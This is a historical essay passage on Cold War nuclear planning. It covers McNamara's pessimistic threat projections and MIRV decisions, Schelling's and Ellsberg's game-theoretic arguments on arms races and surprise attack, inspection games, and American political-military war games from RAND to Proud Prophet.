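From 1965, Pentagon planners tested American forces against a "greater-than-expected threat", a deliberately pessimistic projection that went beyond the intelligence estimates. In the worst case they imagined, the Soviets would put accurate MIRVs on their largest ICBM, the SS-9, and also build a nationwide missile defence. The MIRVs would destroy most of the Minutemen in their silos, and the defence would stop much of what was left.

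The 1965 memorandum reported no evidence of a Soviet MIRV programme, but the planners assumed that the Soviets would have MIRVs on the same date as the United States. For the reliability, explosive power and accuracy of Soviet weapons, they used the values least favourable to the United States. They also assumed that the Soviets would have more than 4,000 long-range interceptors and that American commanders could not change their tactics to get around them.

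This test changed which American missile looked most cost-effective. The planners calculated the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of each thousand pounds of working payload that would survive a Soviet attack. They did this for a low attack that destroys 10 percent of the land-based missiles and a high attack that destroys 90 percent.

| American missile | Low attack | High attack |
|---|---|---|
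| Minuteman II, in silos | 4.9 | 44.0 |
| Polaris A-3, on submarines | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Poseidon, on submarines | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Minuteman was by far the cheapest of the three under the low attack, but under the high attack it cost three and a half times as much as Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would carry MIRVs. McNamara called the combined threat "extremely high and very unlikely", but he used it to set 1970 as the date for Poseidon. The next year he recommended putting Poseidon on 31 submarines and MIRVs on 400 Minutemen.

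In the 1966 version of the test, the number of Minutemen surviving a Soviet attack fell from 710 in 1970 to 90 in 1974. Under the strongest threat in the intelligence estimates, about 470 would have survived in 1974. The pessimistic projection for 1974 included 200 SS-9s with six warheads each and 7,200 Soviet interceptors. According to Norris and Cochran's figures, Soviet ICBMs still carried only one warhead each at the end of that year. The Soviet defence around Moscow had 64 launchers.

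McNamara had good reason not to rely on the intelligence estimates alone. The Soviets were deploying ICBMs faster than the agencies had predicted in 1965, though not faster than in his pessimistic case. New weapons took years to build, and he expected no more than two years' warning of Soviet MIRVs. But this was a better argument for developing MIRVs as a hedge than for deploying them. The 1965 memorandum recommended developing decoys and other aids for penetrating a Soviet defence, and waiting to see what the Soviets built before deciding whether to deploy them. McNamara could have treated MIRVs the same way.

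He wrote in 1966 that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, and that accurate American missiles would force them to spread out, defend or move their own. In the ABM debate he treated that kind of response as a reason for restraint, but he counted it as an advantage of accurate missiles, because the Soviets would have to spend more on protecting their missiles and would have less to spend on threatening American ones.

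### How caution multiplies

The Pentagon's 1963 analysis had already combined several pessimistic assumptions, and the effects of such assumptions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner has 1,000 missiles. Her best estimate is that 80 percent will survive an attack, 80 percent of those will work, 80 percent of those will get past the defences, and 80 percent of those will destroy their targets. She can expect to destroy 0.8^4 × 1,000, or about 410 targets.

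To be safe, she replaces each 80 percent with 60 percent. This lowers each figure by only a quarter, but the result drops to 0.6^4 × 1,000, or about 130 targets. She now needs about 3,200 missiles to be sure of destroying 410.

Suppose she chose 60 percent because she thought there was a 10 percent chance that the true figure was that bad or worse. If the four errors are independent, and under simple assumptions about how they are spread, she can be 90 percent confident of destroying about 230 targets, and needs roughly 1,800 missiles instead of 3,200. Adding a margin at each stage thus requires almost 80 percent more missiles than adding one margin at the end. If the errors are linked, the number she needs is somewhere between the two.

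Kent's memoir describes a case from the mid- to late 1960s involving Tallinn, the Soviet system that the Joint Chiefs had cited as a reason to build an American ABM. American war planners had assigned 200 warheads to destroy it, five for each of 40 suspected sites. Analysts in McNamara's office called this ridiculous. McConnell told Kent to show they were wrong, while Harold Brown, by then Secretary of the Air Force, told him not to produce a whitewash.

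The Defense Intelligence Agency had said that a Tallinn interceptor might be 20 to 80 percent effective. Kent assumed 80 percent, with 15 interceptors at every site. He calculated that 520 of 1,000 American warheads would get through if the planners ignored the sites, and that about 695 would get through to other targets if the planners first used 160 to 200 warheads to destroy the sites. He told the critics that a planner should prepare for the worst case, and their report had no effect.

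Kent's arithmetic was right, but the number of warheads it produced depended on the 80 percent figure. At 20 percent, his method gives one warhead per site, or 40 in all. Kent expected critics to challenge his figure of 15 interceptors, and a lower figure would also have reduced the number of warheads, but they refused to discuss numbers. Since Tallinn turned out to be weak, the planners probably needed few or none of those warheads.

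### What MIRVs did, and who else wanted them

In 1966 McNamara projected that in mid-1976 the United States would have 1,683 missiles with 6,931 warheads, about four per missile, and the Soviets would have between 1,083 and 1,608 missile warheads. The cap on launchers therefore allowed a large increase in the number of targets those launchers could hit.

MIRVs also made missiles in silos less safe. Consider again the two countries with 100 missiles each in silos, where an attacker had to use its whole force to destroy half of the other's. If each missile carries three warheads, and each warhead still has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, the attacker can fire 67 missiles, aim two warheads at every silo, and destroy 75 on average. Striking first now leaves the attacker ahead, with 33 missiles to its victim's 25. The real effect depended on accuracy, and Poseidon's small warheads were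 poorly suited to attacking silos. But a Soviet planner could not assume that American warheads would stay inaccurate.

After the Soviets deployed their own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, many Americans feared for the Minuteman force. This alarm about a "window of vulnerability" opened the way for the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually a new missile defence programme, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Some American experts objected at the time that a nuclear attack was too uncertain for the Soviets to exploit any advantage.

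The greater-than-expected threat cannot fully explain MIRVs. The Pentagon decided in autumn 1964 to go ahead with a MIRV for Minuteman and a larger submarine missile, a year before the memorandum that tested them against the combined threat. The test later gave Poseidon a deadline and supplied a strong argument for deployment. Defense Department witnesses told Congress in 1968 and 1969 that the original purpose had been to cover more targets, not to get through Soviet defences.

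Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), the main history of the decision, finds several motives. Weapons designers had a promising technology, military planners had more targets than missiles, and McNamara's office wanted insurance and value for money, so few people in the government had a reason to oppose MIRVs. McNamara gave two reasons for Poseidon in 1966, the first being that it did much more per dollar than Polaris. MIRVs may also have made it easier to refuse the Air Force more missiles. The 1965 memorandum that recommended MIRVs for Minuteman also reported that the Air Force now accepted a force of 1,000 missiles.

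### The 1969 dispute over Minuteman

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a version of the missile defence that would first protect Minuteman silos. McNamara had considered defending the silos in 1966, when his staff calculated that, if the Soviet threat in 1974 was greater than expected, a light defence would raise the number of surviving Minutemen from 90 to 280. Safeguard would be worth building only if the silos were in danger, so the Senate debate was mainly about how many Minutemen would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s.

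George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist and former Pentagon official, opposed Safeguard. He estimated that about a quarter of the force would survive even if the Soviets had 500 SS-9s with accurate MIRVs, and that this quarter alone could devastate the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, estimated that about 5 percent would survive.

The two calculations rested on different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, how many warheads each SS-9 would carry and how powerful they would be, and whether the Soviets could quickly replace missiles that failed at launch. Even small differences in these assumptions could account for the gap between the two results. For example, suppose the Soviets aim two warheads at every silo. If each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying it, a quarter of the silos survive. If the chance is 78 percent, about 5 percent survive.

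Wohlstetter showed that Rathjens's blast figure assumed stronger silos than the official data supported. But correcting it did not settle whether the United States needed Safeguard, because both calculations assumed a Soviet force that did not yet exist and neither counted the American submarines, which an attack on silos would leave untouched.

Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine how both sides had behaved. Its committee published a report in 1971 that largely agreed with him and criticised Rathjens and other opponents of Safeguard for errors and misleading analysis. Rathjens and his allies had refused to take part, arguing that the society was judging a narrow piece of arithmetic and ignoring the larger question of whether Safeguard would work or was needed. Some of the society's members also objected that it should not rule on a political dispute. By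 the time the report appeared, the Senate had let Safeguard go ahead, in August 1969, after the vice president broke a tied vote.

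## Did nuclear game theory favour racing or restraint?

Rathjens and Wohlstetter calculated how many Minutemen a Soviet attack could destroy, but they could not calculate whether Soviet leaders would want to attack. In game theory the analyst assumes an answer, and that assumption largely determines whether the theory favours building or restraint. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who also worked with RAND, used game theory to argue for protecting weapons and limiting the most dangerous ones. He also used it to explain how a government could get its way by making war more likely.

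### Two games that differ in one preference

In the tables below, country A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

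In an assurance game, each country prefers mutual restraint to a lead:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both countries hold back, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both build, because a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too. Each country's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 50 percent.

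The trust A needs depends heavily on what happens if it holds back alone. If B's new missiles could disarm A, A's payoff for holding back alone falls from 1 to −2, and A must be more than 80 percent sure that B will hold back too. If A's missiles are safe on submarines and the payoff is 1.75, A needs to be only more than 20 percent sure. A government that protects its own forces can therefore reasonably hold back even when it mostly distrusts its rival.

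The assurance game describes two cautious actors, and the Prisoner's Dilemma describes two competitive ones.

### What changes when the game repeats

The superpowers made these choices every year for decades, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each country holds back until the other builds, and then builds forever. A country that builds first gains 1 that year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If *d* is the chance that the rivalry continues from one year to the next, the expected loss is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). The loss is at least as large as the gain when *d* is 50 percent or more.

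If the cheater can hide its new weapons for three years, it collects the gain three times before the punishment starts, and *d* must be at least 79 percent for restraint to hold. Satellites made concealment harder, which made restraint easier to sustain. But it is also stable for both countries to build every year, and the threat of later punishment does little to deter a surprise attack that would leave the victim unable to punish.

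In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) used the example of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Each presumably expected the others to resume if it did. Schelling warned that such an arrangement might be temporary. The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, after nearly three years, and the Americans followed within weeks.

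In 1964 Roswell Gilpatric, until recently McNamara's deputy, proposed a broader unwritten understanding, with a 25 percent cut in the military budget. The proposal had no inspections, so Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, asked whether the Soviets would follow an American cut or use it to catch up in secret. Game theory could not answer this question, which amounts to asking which of the two tables was right.

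### How fear could start a war that nobody wanted

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war. He reprinted the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. The argument begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

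Schelling gave each country a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. This is an assurance game, since even a successful attack is worse than peace. He then supposed that each country had some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, accident or mistake. If the rival's chance of such an attack is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is below 50 percent.

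If the chance is 20 percent on each side, both governments can see that neither has a good reason to attack, and the danger stays at 20 percent. If it is 80 percent, both attack at once. If only one country is over the limit, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable country expects this and attacks too. Between players who calculate like this, fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain, rather than building up gradually.

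Schelling argued that warning systems could gradually make both rivals quicker to fire. A radar operator can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. A commander who demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to become quicker to fire too.

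Suppose each country's chance of a mistaken attack during a crisis is 1 percent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances are then 2 percent. If each country instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both are 10 percent. Economists use the same arithmetic to calculate how one person's spending becomes another's income, and Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist.

Both countries would be safer if each demanded more evidence before firing, but such a deal would be hard to enforce because neither can see how long the other's commanders will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looked for changes that a rival could observe. The richer country might pay to improve the other's warning system. A country might even benefit from losing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, if this removed a nervous rival's reason to fire first.

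In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, offered a way to compare weapons by their effect on this danger. He defined the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the chance of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first. If peace is worth 100, striking first 20 and being struck first 0, the critical risk is 80 percent. If American bombers become easier to destroy, raising the value of striking first to 60, the critical risk falls to 40 percent, so a much less convincing alarm could lead to war.

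Ellsberg applied this to unprotected American missiles in Europe. These would add little to American retaliation, because the Soviets could destroy them in a surprise attack, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If the missiles lower the Soviet payoff for being struck first from 0 to −100, the critical risk again falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. Submarine missiles also make a Soviet first strike less attractive, but they improve an American first strike less than unprotected missiles do. The United States had already agreed to put unprotected missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey by the time Ellsberg wrote.

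### Protect the weapons, not the cities

Schelling's theory led him to give advice that many supporters of disarmament found strange. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union each to protect the weapons that could destroy the other's cities, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to shoot first. He thought the United States should search hard for ways to detect Soviet submarines, so that it could learn how to hide its own, while hoping that no such ways existed.

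He also showed that a higher limit on missiles could be safer than a lower one. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one.

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | Just over 800 | 2 |
| 800 | Just over 2,400 | 3 |

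With 800 missiles on each side, a country would have to triple its force in secret before a first strike looked promising. Schelling said this example was too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. The example also depends on each missile carrying only one warhead. If each carries three, an attacker can aim 2,400 warheads at the other side's 800 missiles, and two equal forces of 800 are as vulnerable as two forces of 200 with single warheads.

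In the summer of 1960, a group of scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to rethink disarmament. Schelling and Morton Halperin drew the group's ideas together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms race, and to limit the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls this the most widely used definition of arms control. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), the book proposed no final level of armament and allowed for increases in some weapons as well as cuts in others.

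The practical advice was to protect retaliatory forces, help the two governments avoid false alarms and misunderstandings, and limit weapons most useful in a first strike. In his 1960 article, Schelling suggested that the two countries might put radar stations on each other's territory, or ban large nuclear tests so that neither could be confident of destroying the other's silos. He argued that none of this required trust, because both governments would be safer if striking first brought less advantage.

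He also saw that such deals would be hard to make, because whether a weapon was stabilising depended on detailed analysis and the answer could change within a year. One of his examples was a warning satellite that turns out to be useful for choosing targets. The photographs that ended the missile gap similarly showed American planners where to aim.

### Using the danger of war as a threat

The same book also contains a strategy for a competitive actor. No sane government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, so a threat to start one is hard to believe. But a government could take a step that might lead to war by accident, and refuse to reverse it until the other side gave in. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat, where the other passenger will not believe a threat to capsize it but may give in once it starts to tip.

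He imagined exposing both countries to a 1 percent risk of disaster for every week that the enemy refused to comply. After six months, the total risk would be about 23 percent. A government that used this method and avoided war would have learned little about whether it was safe, and using it again would be no safer.

Threatening a rival with the risk of an unintended war conflicts with the advice on accidents, because better communication and calmer warning systems make such a war less likely and so weaken the threat. A cautious government and a competitive one could both find support in Schelling's book, but they would want different things from their weapons.

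### Inspectors and secrets

Governments also used mathematicians to study whether they could detect cheating. An underground nuclear test can look like a small earthquake, so in early 1963 the United States wanted the right to inspect Soviet territory seven times a year. The Soviets offered two or three inspections.

If there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would catch a single secret test 35 percent of the time. Cheating would not be worthwhile if Soviet leaders thought getting caught was at least twice as bad as a successful test was good. With two inspections, the chance of catching the test would fall to 10 percent, and getting caught would have to be nine times as bad. The United States could defend seven inspections and the Soviet Union two, because the answer depended on how much Soviet leaders would mind getting caught.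 The calculation also leaves out the Soviet fear that inspectors would be spies. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

An inspection game also includes the inspector's incentives. Suppose the inspector loses 1 point by checking a tremor and 10 by missing a secret test, while the other country gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if caught. An inspector who was sure that nobody cheated would stop checking, and the other country would then gain by cheating. The only stable result is for the inspector to check 20 percent of tremors and the other country to cheat 10 percent of the time.

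The inspector can do better by publicly committing to check 21 percent of tremors, without revealing which ones. Cheating then leaves the other country worse off on average, so it should stop. The inspector's average loss per tremor falls from 1 to 0.21. Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, published this result in 1966. It supports a fixed inspection rule over letting officials decide each time, provided the other side believes the inspector will keep carrying out inspections that find nothing.

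Between 1965 and 1968, Maschler, Robert Aumann and several other game theorists wrote reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The US and Soviet governments were discussing step-by-step disarmament, but each knew things about its own forces that the other did not. The theorists studied how a government should use secret information when any action it took might reveal that information.

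In a simple version of their problem, one side has a secret weapon that works in only one of two places, East or West. The owner knows which, and its rival can guard only one place at a time. If they play once, the owner should try the place where the weapon works, and it will succeed half the time. If they play ten times and the owner does the same, the rival will see the first move and guard that place from then on, so the owner can expect only half a success in total. If the owner instead chooses East or West at random each round, as if it did not know the secret, it succeeds a quarter of the time and can expect 2.5 successes.

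Aumann and Maschler found that in other games the informed player should reveal all or part of what it knows. Their theory became important in economics, and later models of technology races also deal with private information. It was much less useful to a negotiator in Geneva, who would first have needed to know the payoffs and how likely each possible secret was. It is hard to identify an American proposal that came from it.

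### The case against the game theorists

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacked nuclear strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He argued that they took Soviet hostility as given, although American policy could help create it, and that they hid moral choices in their payoffs, such as how many deaths a political goal was worth. For Rapoport, the Prisoner's Dilemma showed the limits of strategic thinking, because two people who each calculate their own advantage end up worse off than two who ask what would happen if both acted the same way.

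The political scientist Philip Green made a related complaint in *Deadly Logic* (1966). He thought deterrence theorists presented political and moral judgments as technical expertise, and that their apparent rigour made it harder for others to object. Some of RAND's own social scientists had said something similar a decade earlier. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), they thought the mathematicians had hidden judgment in their variables while claiming to have removed it.

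The result of Ellsberg's formula can depend heavily on an unstated judgment about how much the Soviets valued a successful first strike, which nobody could measure. If peace is worth 100 to them and being struck first is worth 0, the critical risk is 80 percent when they value a successful first strike at 20. An analyst who thinks they value it at 95 gets 5 percent, and will see almost any weakness in American forces as an emergency.

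Schelling had a good answer to the charge that he assumed a purely hostile opponent. His argument about surprise attack starts with two governments that prefer peace. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in *Operations Research*, goes further and treats enemies as sharing some interests even in war. Rapoport's criticism applies better to analysts who assumed that the Soviets would attack whenever the odds looked favourable.

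The defence against the charge of hidden values is weaker. Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could give answers. He complained that officials rejected such models as too simple and then relied on cruder ones they never wrote down. This is a fair reply, because a critic can challenge a number on paper more easily than an unstated assumption. But it works only if the analyst shows how the conclusion changes with the payoffs and the reader knows enough to question them.

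*Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), a later RAND study, supports part of the critics' case. Davis invented scenarios that led to a nuclear first strike and compared them with research on how people make mistakes. In most of the scenarios, leaders attacked out of desperation or fatalism, for example because they believed total war was inevitable. Davis concluded that analysts usually gave too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons. Invented scenarios are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but Schelling's burglar example was also invented, and no one has ever launched a nuclear first strike against a nuclear power, so there are no real cases to study.

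### Did anyone in power use it?

Game theorists had much less control over American nuclear policy than is popularly imagined. Wohlstetter later called the popular image "a vast exaggeration". He had his own reputation to protect, but RAND's failures are evidence for his view. Emery describes how RAND's mathematicians tried in the 1950s to turn the Cold War into a formal game and gave up because they could not express human behaviour in useful numbers.

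Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* follows game theory from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book to its revival in economics in the 1980s. A *Nature* review of Erickson's book (2015) describes the theory moving from economics to arms control, then to evolutionary biology and back again. This shows that researchers in many fields found the theory useful, but not that it led a president or defence secretary to buy fewer missiles.

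McNamara made his case to presidents with tables of costs, deaths and surviving missiles. He was reasoning about a two-player game when he told Johnson that the Soviets would certainly respond to an American missile defence, but he did not need a payoff table to do it. Davis doubts that technical calculations often overawe political leaders.

The theory's less formal ideas probably had more influence. *The emergence of cooperation (2009)* argues that American experts played a key role in creating an understanding of arms control that both superpowers could share. Nobody had experience of nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations of it partly on abstract models. Among the experts, Halperin worked in the Pentagon and then for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, while Schelling advised officials and ran crisis games for them.

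It is hard to tell whether game theory influenced decisions or was used to justify them. The Navy began developing Polaris before Schelling wrote about surprise attack in 1958, so his theory could not have caused the programme, although it gave the Navy an excellent reason to continue. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after Schelling and others had called for better communication, but also after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments had found out for themselves how slowly their messages travelled.

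By the 1980s, almost anyone could use the word "stability" to support their position. Davis complained that people called the weapons they liked stabilising and the ones they disliked destabilising, with no clear idea of what either word meant.

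## What did war games teach the people who played them?

A game theorist had to decide what Soviet leaders wanted before working out what they would do, while the organiser of a war game could leave that question to the people playing the leaders. Players in American games usually avoided using nuclear weapons, and some came away with more sympathy for the officials who had to make such decisions. There is much less evidence that the games changed American arms purchases.

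### How a game runs

Caffrey (2000) traces modern war games to 1811, when a Prussian official named Reisswitz built a table of model terrain with blocks for military units. Each side gave its orders to an umpire, who used tables and a die to work out the losses and told each side only what it would have known in a real battle. A political-military game also has an umpire but relies much less on tables, because nobody has reliable figures for how a French cabinet will respond to a Soviet threat.

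The organisers write a scenario, usually a crisis in the near future, and assign the players to teams. Paul Bracken says in *The Second Nuclear Age* that the players are typically diplomats, retired officials and military officers, often with a few academics. Each team discusses the situation and writes down its move. A control group decides whether the move is possible, what happens as a result, and how much of it the other teams find out. It then moves the clock forward and the teams respond to the new situation.

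After a war game, everyone discusses what they did and why. A team that put its bombers on alert as a warning may learn that its opponents thought it was preparing to attack.

The control group strongly influences the outcome. If it decides that a blockade leads to shooting, the players face a war that none of them chose. The choice of scenario can also be controversial. Bracken gives the example of a game in which Iran has nuclear weapons, although official American policy is to stop it from getting them.

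### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists designed separate "Cold War Games". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, John Emery's study of the RAND archives, compares the two games.

The mathematicians' players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage their rivals or go to war, and they could see each other's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgment when building the model but not when playing it. He described a player as "something like an analogue computer". In one early game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The last round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

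The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Specialists on each region played its governments and sent written moves to referees, who could leak true or false information to the other teams. Another group played "Nature" and introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. In the fourth round, three senior American diplomats joined RAND's specialists, and the 13 team members spent nearly all their working time on the game for a month.

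The players found war gaming exhausting. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, reported that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. After a later game at MIT, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat said he sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state.

Emery argues that the social scientists' game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions, and that this restrained them. If fear of retaliation had been the only influence, he reasons, both groups should have held back. But he admits that nobody knows for certain why the players in the mathematicians' game were so quick to use nuclear weapons.

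The mathematicians' rules suggest a simpler explanation. A country that attacked before anyone had hit it that year could destroy 50 percent of its target's capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military. If someone had already hit the attacker, the figures fell to 30, 15 and 15 percent. Striking first therefore did about twice as much damage to people and forces as striking back. A third set of losses, 60, 40 and 30 percent, applied in all cases, so this advantage may have disappeared in the heaviest attacks. But the designers had written into their rules much of what Schelling later called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

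The social scientists' rules may have made peace more likely. Every team except the American one had to act as it thought its government really would. The Soviet team chose to modernise its forces while avoiding any sensational aggression. If the experts playing Moscow believe it wants to avoid war, the game will probably stay peaceful, however the players feel about nuclear weapons.

The two games also had different players and purposes, and each ran only a few times, so comparing them cannot show how much emotion mattered. Davison's observation is better evidence because he compared how people behaved in the game with what the same people had argued outside it.

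### Twenty-six games

The social scientists' method spread to the State Department and universities. MIT Political Science's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* gives much of the credit for modern war gaming to Lincoln Bloomfield, an MIT professor and former State Department official who began running games there in 1958.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified and other records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. The players included senior diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists. They used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review for the scholarly network H-Diplo, lists how many games contained each kind of argument against using them:

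| Argument | What the players said | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work well | 9 |
| Reputation | Allies or the public would turn against us | 8 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | It would make later use more likely | 1 |

Later in the review, Ludvik says ethics came up in two games rather than three. Either figure is low, and he takes the rarity of ethical discussion as evidence against the theory that a moral taboo has prevented nuclear war. Emery disagrees. He thinks nuclear strategists considered moral language unprofessional, so players could have had moral objections but given practical reasons instead.

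Ludvik also points out that most of the arguments appeared together. Deterrence was the only argument in five games and practicality in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so the records cannot show whether concern for reputation would have been enough by itself to stop anyone.

The scenarios are another problem. Pauly's appendix describes one game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were putting down a revolt in Poland, as they had in Hungary in 1956, nobody would expect an American president to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one game, EPSILON 72, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the fighting and also feared escalation, but Pauly recorded only deterrence.

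The game DETEX was designed to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American players still could not see how using them would prevent further attacks.

Two of the 26 games led to nuclear use. If real crises did so at the same rate, nine crises would carry about an even chance of at least one nuclear use. The sample is so small that, even if the games were all comparable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent.

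Players know that nobody will die, which might make them reckless. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence policy, adds that games give players a strong bias towards action. Both points make the players' restraint more impressive. On the other hand, an official playing in front of colleagues may show restraint to look responsible. The players seem to have taken the games seriously, as 50 of 77 respondents to a survey about the MIT games reported "intense" or "extreme" emotional involvement.

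The officials were also more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, which is a reason not to judge leaders by opinion polls. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American military deaths rose.

### Berlin and Vietnam

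In September 1961, a few weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Schelling ran games about Berlin for American officials at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Walt Rostow, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, had asked for them. The teams argued and manoeuvred over Western access to the city, and the organisers found it very hard to get them to fight at all.

John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark suggests the games captured what it was like to make decisions in a crisis. It is weak evidence that they made anyone more cautious in 1962, since Kennedy had not played them and had many other reasons to be careful.

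Players got a more specific warning from the SIGMA games, which the Joint Chiefs' war-gaming staff ran in April and September 1964 to explore whether military pressure would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In both games the North Vietnamese team kept supporting the insurgency despite the bombing, and the American team had to choose between a much larger war and failure. Senior officials took part, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed its first ground combat troops in South Vietnam.

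An official who favoured bombing could easily discount the result of the SIGMA games by saying that it only reflected the opinions of the people who had played Hanoi. The games also offered a president who was afraid of losing South Vietnam no acceptable alternative. Their apparent accuracy does not show that war games are generally good at prediction, because people are more likely to remember a game that turned out to be right.

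### The casualty briefings

Presidents heard about nuclear war mainly through briefings. Each year the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose studies General Taylor later tried to revive, calculated how a general war would go. Its staff assumed a date, a set of forces and a way for the war to begin, then worked out the damage. No one played the leaders, so the studies left out the possibility that a leader would decide to stop the war.

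After an early briefing of this kind in January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the American economy would collapse almost completely in the war it described. About 65 percent of the population would need medical care, and most of them would have no chance of getting it. The Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage. In a second version of the war, the United States had a month's warning, but its losses were not significantly lower. Eisenhower noted that the only way to reduce them would be to strike first during that month, which he thought was against American traditions and practically impossible.

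When Kennedy heard the subcommittee's report in July 1961, he asked whether anyone had assessed what an American first strike would do to the Soviet Union, and how long people would have to stay in shelters. According to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, Kennedy said after a briefing on nuclear war, "And we call ourselves the human race." In September 1963 he asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. The briefing officer said they would be, and agreed that this meant a nuclear stalemate.

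The figures clearly affected both presidents and gave them good reasons to avoid a nuclear war. But the number of American strategic warheads rose by almost half between 1956 and 1960. Two months after Kennedy heard about the stalemate, his officials were still arguing about whether to build 950 Minutemen or 1,200. A president who believed nobody could win a nuclear war might still want more missiles to make sure the other side also believed that nobody could win.

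The subcommittee did influence how the United States planned to use its weapons. A study by its director, General Thomas Hickey, compared lists of Soviet targets and recommended a mix of military sites and cities. Eisenhower approved this approach in early 1960, and it became the basis of the first unified American plan for nuclear war. The plan set out what commanders should aim at and gave the services a long list of targets that needed weapons.

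### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon held an unusually ambitious game called Proud Prophet. The idea was originally Schelling's, and in November 1981 he discussed it with Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, who agreed to take part. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department played, and Schelling directed the control group.

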